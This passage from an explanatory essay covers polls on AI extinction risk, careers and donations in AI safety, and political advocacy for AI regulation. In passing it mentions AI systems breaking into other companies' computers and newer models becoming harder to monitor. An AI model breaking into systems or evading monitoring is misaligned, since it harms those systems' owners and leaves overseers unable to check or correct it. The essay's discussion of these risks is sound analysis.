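The highest figure for concern about survival comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. It found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

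A poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, produced a much lower figure than these results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of those polled, between 29 May and 3 June, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The wording of the questions accounts for much of the difference.

| Pollster | When, in 2026 | What people were judging | Result |
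|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Politico | September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least moderate; 17% said almost certain |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

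Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the surveys of AI researchers, could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. So the 73% doesn't mean that three quarters of Americans expect a disaster.

The answers about likelihood also don't work well as probabilities. If "likely" means at least an even chance, the 27% in The Argument's poll would alone put the public's average estimate at 13.5% or more, not far below the researchers' mean of 16.2%. But when YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, 25% called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI and 70% for nuclear weapons. They were probably expressing how frightening or plausible each scenario seemed. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and in 2023 AI ranked well below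 nuclear weapons and world war.

### Misuse, safety standards and the pace of development

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose human misuse, by 52% to 33%, only weeks after heavy news coverage of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. The 2014 op-ed was mainly about losing control of machines, which is not the public's main fear. But misuse and loss of control can both be catastrophic, and independent testing could reduce both risks.

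The public strongly supports such testing. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Support for stopping development is much weaker. When Quinnipiac offered four choices for what American companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Agreement was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. Many people who support a pause would probably accept a slowdown if a pollster offered them one.

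*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

### Whether the concern lasted

The September polls can't show whether concern lasted, because pollsters conducted them within a month of the warnings. The decline after 2023 suggests that fear of extinction can fade once news coverage shifts to other topics.

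General unease about AI is older and seems steadier. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is higher than the AP-NORC figure from late September, although the two polls used different methods. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Public hostility to rapid AI development therefore predates the autumn's warnings and may well outlast them.

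### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew asked about daily life rather than extinction, so its results are only a rough guide to fear of catastrophe.

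The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates that concern is growing in Britain too. But if the pattern Pew found also holds for catastrophic risks, some of the governments that would have to join an international agreement face much less public pressure than the American government does.

### Concern compared with other priorities

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain found that 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. People who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than everyone else to give AI high priority (roughly 7% compared with about 5%).

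The figure is even lower when the question is open. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. The government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%. Fewer than 1% named the advance of computers or technology, the category that would include AI. The share was also below 1% in every earlier month of 2026 except April, when it was 1%.

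People may want action on a problem that ranks low on such a list. Only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change in July, but most people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to minimise environmental harm in its approach to AI.

Large majorities support AI safety when pollsters ask only about AI policy. *Trump and AI*, a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% gave safety priority over innovation and 12% chose innovation. The AP-NORC poll let people rate several aims as important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation.

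Much of the worry about AI is about jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks that run around the clock. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers now fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. A politician responding to public concern about AI might reasonably start with retraining or unemployment pay, but these policies don't lower the risk of extinction.

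None of these questions includes a dollar cost for safety. Quinnipiac's question about standards that slow development comes closest, but slower AI is little sacrifice for the 53% who expect AI to do them more harm than good. The hypothetical $2 billion safety programme in the cost-benefit calculation would cost each American about $5.90 a year. Pollsters could ask whether people would pay that, or $100, and what other public spending they would cut instead. The answers would be much better evidence on whether society invests too little than another measure of worry.

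### Why worried people may do little

One possible explanation is that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a related effect with human lives in 1997. They described aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. People valued a programme more if the refugees came from a camp of 11,000 than from a camp of 250,000, so the proportion saved influenced them.

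If people judge AI in the same way, the prospect of eight billion deaths may trouble them little more than the prospect of a few thousand, and they also have rent, illness and other everyday problems to worry about. However, none of these experiments concerned AI, and making a hypothetical donation for birds is very different from voting on national policy.

People also don't give extinction the special importance that many philosophers do. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In the main experiments, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between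 the last two.

A catastrophe that kills everyone adds fewer deaths to one that kills most people than the smaller catastrophe causes by itself, but it also prevents recovery and all future generations. In one sample, only 23% of people considered extinction uniquely bad, meaning they saw a greater difference between the two catastrophes than between the smaller one and no catastrophe.

Other groups answered altered versions of the question. When the victims were zebras instead of people, 44% found extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, 47% did. The share also rose when Schubert and colleagues asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and most people found extinction uniquely bad if survival would have led to a very good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering,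 which are enormous in both catastrophes.

Participants still thought that humanity should prevent extinction. Their answers also fit Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending, which is based on preventing the deaths of people now alive. A campaign that relied on the loss of trillions of future lives would have to persuade most of its audience to care about something they don't normally consider.

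Voters may also not act on AI risk even when they have the numbers right. They may think AI is dangerous but see no candidate who would reduce the danger, which gives them good reason to choose a candidate based on the cost of living instead. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Voters polled by The Argument opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries most exposed to AI so far. Opinion might therefore change quickly after an accident. That change would come late for research that takes years, and it would not help if society could not recover from the first serious accident.

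### A change of mind at Harvard

A better explanation of the danger can make some people more worried, at least shortly afterwards. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

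About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54) chose the same range again, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

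| How much people had already heard of the arguments | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support a conclusion about experts in general.

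The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its answers don't show what the public thinks. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did.

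The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people who answered beforehand didn't answer afterwards, and they may have been the less impressed ones. Soares, the speaker, was one of the two people who ran the study. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted, or whether anyone went on to donate, volunteer or write to a politician.

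Still, the result is more encouraging for campaigners than Field's experiment, in which AI specialists read a short warning and barely changed their opinions. An hour of discussion may persuade people better than a short text, or people who come to hear an argument may be easier to persuade.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that more public fear of extinction would do damage. They argue that attention is limited, so headlines about extinction displace those about biased hiring software, faked videos or lost jobs, which are hurting people now. Talk of extinction may also benefit AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws regulators' attention to distant dangers.

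Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of this argument about public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how concerned they were about various dangers.

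Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Immediate harms worried them much more than extinction, whatever they had read. Worrying more about one danger from AI therefore doesn't seem to require worrying less about another.

The polls fit this result. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about some technology ending the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. In September, after weeks of headlines about extinction, more people still worried about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents.

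The experiments measured what people felt soon after reading a few headlines, so they can't rule out slower effects from years of coverage. They also don't cover settings where attention or money really is scarce, such as a parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill, or a foundation that can't spend the same dollar on both biased software and runaway agents. Critics who make the distraction argument about laws and grants need evidence of what legislators and funders dropped, which a survey of the public can't provide.

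Some measures also serve both purposes. Independent auditors can check a model for dangerous abilities and bias at the same time, and a law that makes companies report serious incidents can cover both kinds of harm. The two purposes conflict more over research money, because a method for detecting deception in an advanced model may not help someone rejected for a job by a faulty program.

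## Working on the problem or donating to it

People who worry about advanced AI may still doubt that they can make a difference. One of the companies building it is worth about $1.5 trillion, and the largest safety funder expects to give away about $1 billion this year. One more researcher or donor will almost certainly not determine whether a catastrophe happens.

### A small chance of affecting a large outcome

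The usual reply accepts that the chance is tiny and multiplies it by what is at stake to get the choice's expected value, meaning its average result if people could make the same choice many times. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates in its guide *Loss of control* that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Suppose 3,000 people lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point over ten years, a figure invented for this example. Each worker's average share of that reduction is 1 in 300,000. She has a 99.9997% chance of changing nothing, but the expected value of her work is about 27,000 lives, which is eight billion divided by 300,000.

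A newcomer will probably achieve less than the average, because others have already taken up the most promising work. If she achieves a tenth as much, the figure is 2,700 lives. If the whole field also lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the figure is 27. Someone who instead gives $10,000 a year to buy bed nets saves about 20 people in ten years, at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 a life. So the career would save more lives even under these very pessimistic assumptions, but donating would save more if the career's effect were another ten times smaller, and nobody has measured that effect precisely enough to rule this out.

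The guess could also have the wrong sign, because the work might do harm. Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that most action on AI comes with uncertainty about whether it helps or harms. If a project has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. People are also poor judges of their own projects, so anyone who relies on this argument has good reason to ask outsiders whether the work might backfire.

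Another objection is that the argument demands too much. A worker who expects to save 2,700 lives in ten years saves one about every seven hours of work, so taking evenings off seems to mean saving fewer lives. Exhausted people do bad work, which partly answers the objection. Expected value also only ranks the options, and a person can decide how much of her time or income to give before she asks where it would do the most good.

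### Doing one's share

Another argument is that each person should do what would solve the problem if everyone in their position did the same, even if no one person makes a noticeable difference. Most people think about taxes this way, since no single taxpayer's money determines whether a hospital opens.

People usually owe less under the fair-share argument. With a 1% risk, the simple rule in the cost-benefit calculation supported spending about $100 a year per American. By that estimate, an American who gives $100 a year has done her share, even if her neighbours give nothing. The argument still depends on guesses, because someone has to estimate the total before dividing it.

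It is less clear what people owe when others don't contribute. If two adults pass two drowning children and one adult walks on, most people would expect the other to save both children if she easily could. But nobody can make up for 340 million people who each fail to give $100, so the duty to do more must have a limit. Shares also need not be equal, since people with scarce skills can do more for the same personal sacrifice, and people who profit from AI or helped to build it arguably owe more.

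### Who would otherwise do the job

Both arguments can mislead someone choosing a job if she credits herself with everything she would do there. Her effect is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, which depends on who would take it instead.

Suppose a non-profit that tests AI models has one vacancy. Ana, the best applicant, would find ten dangerous faults a year, and the runner-up would find nine.

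| Situation | Faults found if Ana takes the job | Faults found if she doesn't | Her effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner-up leaves the field if he is turned down | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| He would instead fill a post that otherwise stays empty, and find 7 faults there | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Nobody else is suitable | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| He leaves the field if turned down, and Ana would otherwise donate enough to pay for work that finds 4 faults | 10 | 13 | −3 |

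Ana does the same work in every row, but her effect ranges from ten faults to minus three. In the last row, she would do more good by keeping a well-paid job elsewhere and donating, a strategy called earning to give.

Applicants rarely know which row they are in, because the employer has met the runner-up and they haven't. It therefore makes little sense for an applicant to withdraw because someone better might have applied. She can apply and then ask how close the decision was. Replaceability also matters less in research than in this example if the best researcher produces several times as much as the next best.

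### Career advice in 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career paths in September 2026. Three of them, technical safety research, security and hardware, are clearly technical. The others are policy, advocacy, grantmaking, building the field, work related to China, and research on broad strategy.

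People without a technical background also have options. 80,000 Hours recommends managing operations for safety organisations, assisting an executive who does important work, journalism, communications, forecasting, founding new groups and earning to give. An accountant or office manager could help without retraining as a programmer, but would need to find an organisation whose work is worth supporting.

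It is hard to judge a particular person's chances from such a long list. Competition for junior posts is severe, as the low acceptance rate at MATS shows, even though many people in the field say it lacks talent. AI may be making the competition worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers had come to put more weight on judgment and autonomy, relative to technical expertise.

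Anthropic uses AI far more than most employers, so a small non-profit or a government office may still want junior staff. But if safety organisations follow the same path, the advice to "work on AI safety" will suit an experienced security engineer, civil servant or manager better than a new graduate, because the engineer may be the only suitable applicant while the graduate competes with dozens of people who are nearly as good. Each organisation also has reason to hire people trained elsewhere instead of training beginners itself, which could leave the field short of experienced people for years.

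Funded programmes are a cheaper way to try the work than a new degree. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers fellowships, residencies and courses open to people from outside the usual academic and company routes. Most say they don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, and many of this winter's programmes had closed by October. The three programmes the map added in early November were for established technical leaders, senior security professionals, and technical people moving into policy, so experience still helps.

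Some people distrust career advice on AI because it keeps changing. When a reader raised this complaint with Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, he replied that the best opportunities change as the situation changes and people learn more. He thought 80,000 Hours had been too slow to recommend work on AI more strongly after ChatGPT appeared.

Todd's answer is fair to the adviser but less helpful to someone who acted on the old advice. A student who begins a five-year doctorate because safety groups need junior researchers may finish when AI agents do much of that work. When advice is likely to change, people have reason to prefer short commitments and skills that other employers also value. The advice is still worth considering, since a guide unchanged since 2022 would describe a field a fraction of the present size.

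### Whether to work at a frontier company

The advice has shifted most visibly on jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours first published its review of these jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, in June 2023. In that version, Koehler (2023) concluded that the vast majority of roles probably speed up AI progress, including many outside research and engineering. According to Koehler (2024), 80,000 Hours revised the review in May 2024 because events since then had made it more concerned about such work. The review's recommendation is now "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours advises that such a job is the best some people could take, but that some of the jobs may be extremely harmful and anyone who takes one should be willing to leave.

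On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, gave much simpler advice in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He wrote that he had long avoided thinking about the harm his research could do, because he needed to believe it was safe in order to continue. He conceded that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

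Bengio also rejected the two usual excuses for racing, that China or a less moral American company would otherwise get there first. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. He invited people who leave to join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. He was therefore also recruiting, though that doesn't make his argument about the companies wrong.

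In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) described his former colleagues' dilemma: if they stop, less conscientious people take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He was about to join METR, an outside evaluator. He thought governments were unlikely to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see how fast it was advancing, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

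In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) described how good intentions can add to the AI race. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He still thinks the company selects altruistic people. But anyone who believes Anthropic will do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how rarely the company seemed willing to make a decision that risked falling behind.

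Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives the fullest defence of working inside an AI company. In November 2025, eleven months before Bengio's letter, he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and wrote that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to try.

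Carlsmith took the job anyway, and his reasons answer much of what Bengio later wrote. Slowing AI down gives people more time, but somebody has to use it to learn how to make advanced systems safe. A frontier company can also do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example of how to test for danger or producing credible evidence of it. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought a person could do good inside a company that does harm overall, so for him the company's overall effect didn't settle whether to work there.

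This last point applies replaceability correctly, because an employee's decision should depend on what she adds, not on whether the company should exist. But the answer depends on the job. When a capability researcher leaves, the company slows down only if it can't easily replace her, and the pay that companies offer such people suggests that it often can't. "Someone worse would take my place" is therefore a weak excuse for the most talented of them. Good safety researchers are also hard to replace, so when one leaves, the company may lose a check on its conduct. Bengio addressed his call to people who put safety first, and if only safety staff followed it, the companies might become more dangerous without slowing down much.

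Bengio could reply that nobody ever leaves because each person reasons this way alone. A company can replace one researcher, but it couldn't quickly replace several hundred. Public departures can also have effects that don't depend on whether the person is replaced. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the days after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and a further increase when chief executives called for a slowdown. The tenth such resignation will probably attract less notice. Staff can sometimes draw attention without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

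Insiders may not keep that freedom. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had done work that outsiders could hardly have done. One was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and had also looked into why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then staff had been able to disagree openly and consult independent experts. If a company can end that within a week, a job there gives less influence than it seems to. Carlsmith tried to protect himself by agreeing terms with Anthropic beforehand. The company approves what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

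Good people who join Anthropic also lend it their reputation. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had benefited most from AI workers' wish to avoid reckless employers. Some of the engineers it attracts that way will build more capable models. Carlsmith accepted that joining would signal some approval, and he published his disagreements partly to limit that signal. He also admitted that Anthropic already employs a worryingly large share of the people who care about safety, and that he was adding to that share.

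Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds Anthropic's defenders to a stricter standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure what is right for someone who believes that others will build superintelligence anyway, but he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must do everything possible to change the circumstances. By this standard, an employee can't use the race to justify her work unless she and her company are also trying hard to end it.

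Part of the disagreement is technical. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the safety problem is hard but within reach of the company's methods. If the problem is much harder, good staff and good intentions won't be enough. A person deciding on a job can't resolve this, but she can ask narrower questions about the role. The case for accepting is strongest when the work needs access to unreleased models, she can publish the results or report them to an outside evaluator, and a rival wouldn't also use the results to build stronger systems. It is weakest for someone who plans to speed up development for some years in the hope of gaining influence. If companies keep their promises to give outside evaluators the same access as staff, fewer safety researchers will have a reason to work at those companies.

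### What $5,000 adds

Donors also face a replaceability problem. Coefficient Giving grants $1 billion a year, or $5,000 about every two and a half minutes. A $5,000 gift may still do as much good per dollar as a larger one, but the foundation may change its own giving in response. If it would have filled a safety group's budget anyway, someone who gives the group $5,000 only saves the foundation $5,000. Her contribution is then whatever the foundation does with that money, which may be to fund the weakest project it considers worthwhile, or to hold it for later.

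Small donors add the most when they fund projects that a large funder wouldn't have. A large funder might not fund a project because it is too small to justify staff time. If all the money expected this year arrives, each AI safety grantmaker will have to grant $17,000 to $34,000 an hour over a working year of 1,800 hours. At that rate, a $5,000 request would warrant 9 to 17 minutes of a grantmaker's time.

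The main funds are designed for larger sums. Longview Philanthropy looks for donors who can give at least $1 million a year. Macroscopic makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and advises people who donate more than $100,000. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, though it has a programme for people changing careers. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give individuals and new projects as little as $5,000, but it closed in August. BlueDot Impact and Manifund still support small projects.

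A donor may therefore do best by funding something that she knows about and a foundation doesn't. She might pay for a former student to spend two months learning to test models, or cover the travel costs of a local official who has agreed to attend a course on AI. Having known such a person for years, she can judge them better than a grantmaker could in fifteen minutes. But she may misjudge a friend, and a project may lack other funding because it is bad. If she knows of nothing suitable, it is sensible to give to a fund that makes small grants, provided its staff have time to assess them.

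Another reason to want small donors is their independence from AI wealth. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement behind much of this funding has grown too close to AI companies. A nurse or teacher who owns no AI shares can support a watchdog without that financial conflict of interest.

A single gift does little to make a group independent, though. Suppose a watchdog gets 90% of its $2 million budget from one funder. An extra $5,000 from an outsider raises the share from other sources from 10% to 10.2%. Forty such gifts raise it to about 18%, and they might pay for two staff whose jobs don't depend on the main funder. So this argument favours joining other donors in regular support for one group more than scattering single gifts. Small donors have a further advantage in elections, where the law limits what each person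 may give a candidate.

### Giving now or later

With logarithmic returns, the rapid growth of safety funding is a reason to give now, while the chance of an AI crash is a reason to wait. Suppose a donor can give $5,000 today or invest it for two years at 7% a year, which would make it about $5,700. There is a 90% chance that the field's funding doubles by then and a 10% chance that it falls by 80%. Her money would do as much good as about $2,900 does today if funding doubles, and as much as about $28,600 if it falls. The average is about $5,400, so waiting is slightly better. If funding triples instead of doubling, the average drops to about $4,600 and giving now is better.

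The calculation works only if her savings don't fall along with AI shares, which many ordinary pension funds now hold in large amounts. It also assumes that the danger and the good projects will still be there in two years. Neither is certain, and someone who expects the decisive period to come before 2028 should give sooner. People who intend to donate later also sometimes spend the money instead. A donor could reasonably give most of it now and put the rest in a donor-advised fund, which commits it to charity.

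### The case for other causes

The same $5,000 would save about one life if spent on bed nets. A donor who counts all lives equally should prefer AI safety only if $5,000 lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than 1 in 8 billion. At that rate, another $1.85 billion, as much as all grantmakers expect to give this year, would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 22,000.

Many people who take the danger seriously would expect more than that, which would make AI safety the better donation even without counting future generations. But they would be relying on judgement. Researchers have tested bed nets in trials and counted the deaths they prevent, whereas nobody has shown that any sum spent on AI safety has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who has seen enthusiasts overrate their own projects may reasonably divide the estimate by a hundred or more, in which case donating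 to bed nets may do more good.

The choice also depends on what a donor cares about. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI first, still lists global health, factory farming and engineered pandemics among its core problems. A donor who only wants the highest expected value has little reason to divide $5,000, because a gift that small won't exhaust the best opportunities in any of these fields. A donor who wants to do her share on several problems, or who would be troubled to learn that a lifetime of giving had achieved nothing, has a good reason to split it.

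## Political action and public pressure

A law can bind every AI company at once, while a donation funds one more project. In Gan's model of a race, a common rule lowered the risk far more than one company slowing down alone. A $5,000 gift can't buy such a rule, but legislators need votes, including those of people who don't have $5,000 to give. Some people therefore think they do more as citizens than as donors.

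Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but Congress has not required them to. Public concern can go years without leading to a law. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton warned after the November elections that a long debate about social media never produced meaningful regulation from Congress.

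Donations are still needed alongside votes, because donors pay for much of the work of drafting rules and working out how to test models.

### What an hour might be worth

Suppose a million Americans each spend an hour pressing Congress for a law on safety testing, and together they raise its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The average hour then adds 1 in 10 million to that chance. Suppose also that the law would lower each American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $100 per person, or $34 billion across 340 million Americans. The average hour is therefore worth $3,400. Someone who values her spare time at $30 an hour should take part even if her own hour raises the law's chance of passing by only about 1 in a billion.

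All these inputs are invented, and the reasoning goes wrong in several ways. Some hours are worth far less than the average, since one more call about a bill that is certain to pass or fail achieves almost nothing. The law might also do harm, for example by protecting a few large companies from competitors. If it has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the hour is worth $340. Opponents of the bill can use the same calculation to value an hour spent fighting it.

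People also tend to overestimate their own influence. If each of the million callers believed she had a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, their estimates would add up to 1,000 deciding calls for a single outcome. A similar guess would also justify spending an hour on almost any national bill, so the calculation is a reason to do something political but little help in choosing which campaign to join.

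### Contacting legislators

The best evidence that calls change votes comes from Michigan. In 2011, campaigners for a state law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies let two researchers choose at random which legislators would get calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none.

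The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the larger numbers worked no better than the smallest. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. He also expects calls to have less effect on issues that are well known or divide the parties, which is now more true of AI in Congress than of an AI bill in a state committee. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the estimate is imprecise.

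Legislators seem to respond to news about their own voters. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Expertise had less influence in *The Limits of Lobbying*, where Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. A constituent who says where she lives and which bill she supports may therefore do more good than one who sends a technical essay on alignment.

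*Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the American education group 50CAN, concludes that negative framing can shift public opinion but makes people less likely to act together. This is a problem for campaigners on AI risk, because their main message is that everyone might die.

By May 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments, few of whom knew much about the risks from advanced AI. By that December, more than 100 lawmakers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is impressive for a small organisation, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than their colleagues, and adding a name is easy. Britain still has no such law. Andy Burnham's call for people to keep control of AI resembles what ControlAI asked for, but nobody outside his government can tell whether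 the campaign influenced it.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin makes opposition look stronger than it was. The outcome depended on a few Republican votes. Two days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender. She abandoned it after critics said its exceptions would not protect children or musicians, and joined Democrats in proposing to strike the whole provision. Once the provision was clearly going to fail, senators had little reason to defend it on record, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

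Public pressure probably explains part of the outcome of that contest. Polls showed that the moratorium was unpopular, and child-safety groups made it hard to defend. But its opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who were protecting their states' powers, and Tennessee's music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices. These groups would have had influence without the public's phone calls. No experiment separates the effect of the calls from theirs, so the vote is weak evidence that ordinary callers can defeat the AI industry, and better evidence that they can help when powerful officials already agree with them.

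The coalition also had the easier task of blocking a proposal. Its members wanted different things from AI law, but they only had to agree that states should remain free to make it. California used that freedom less than three months later to pass SB 53. The freedom remained insecure, however, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

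### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

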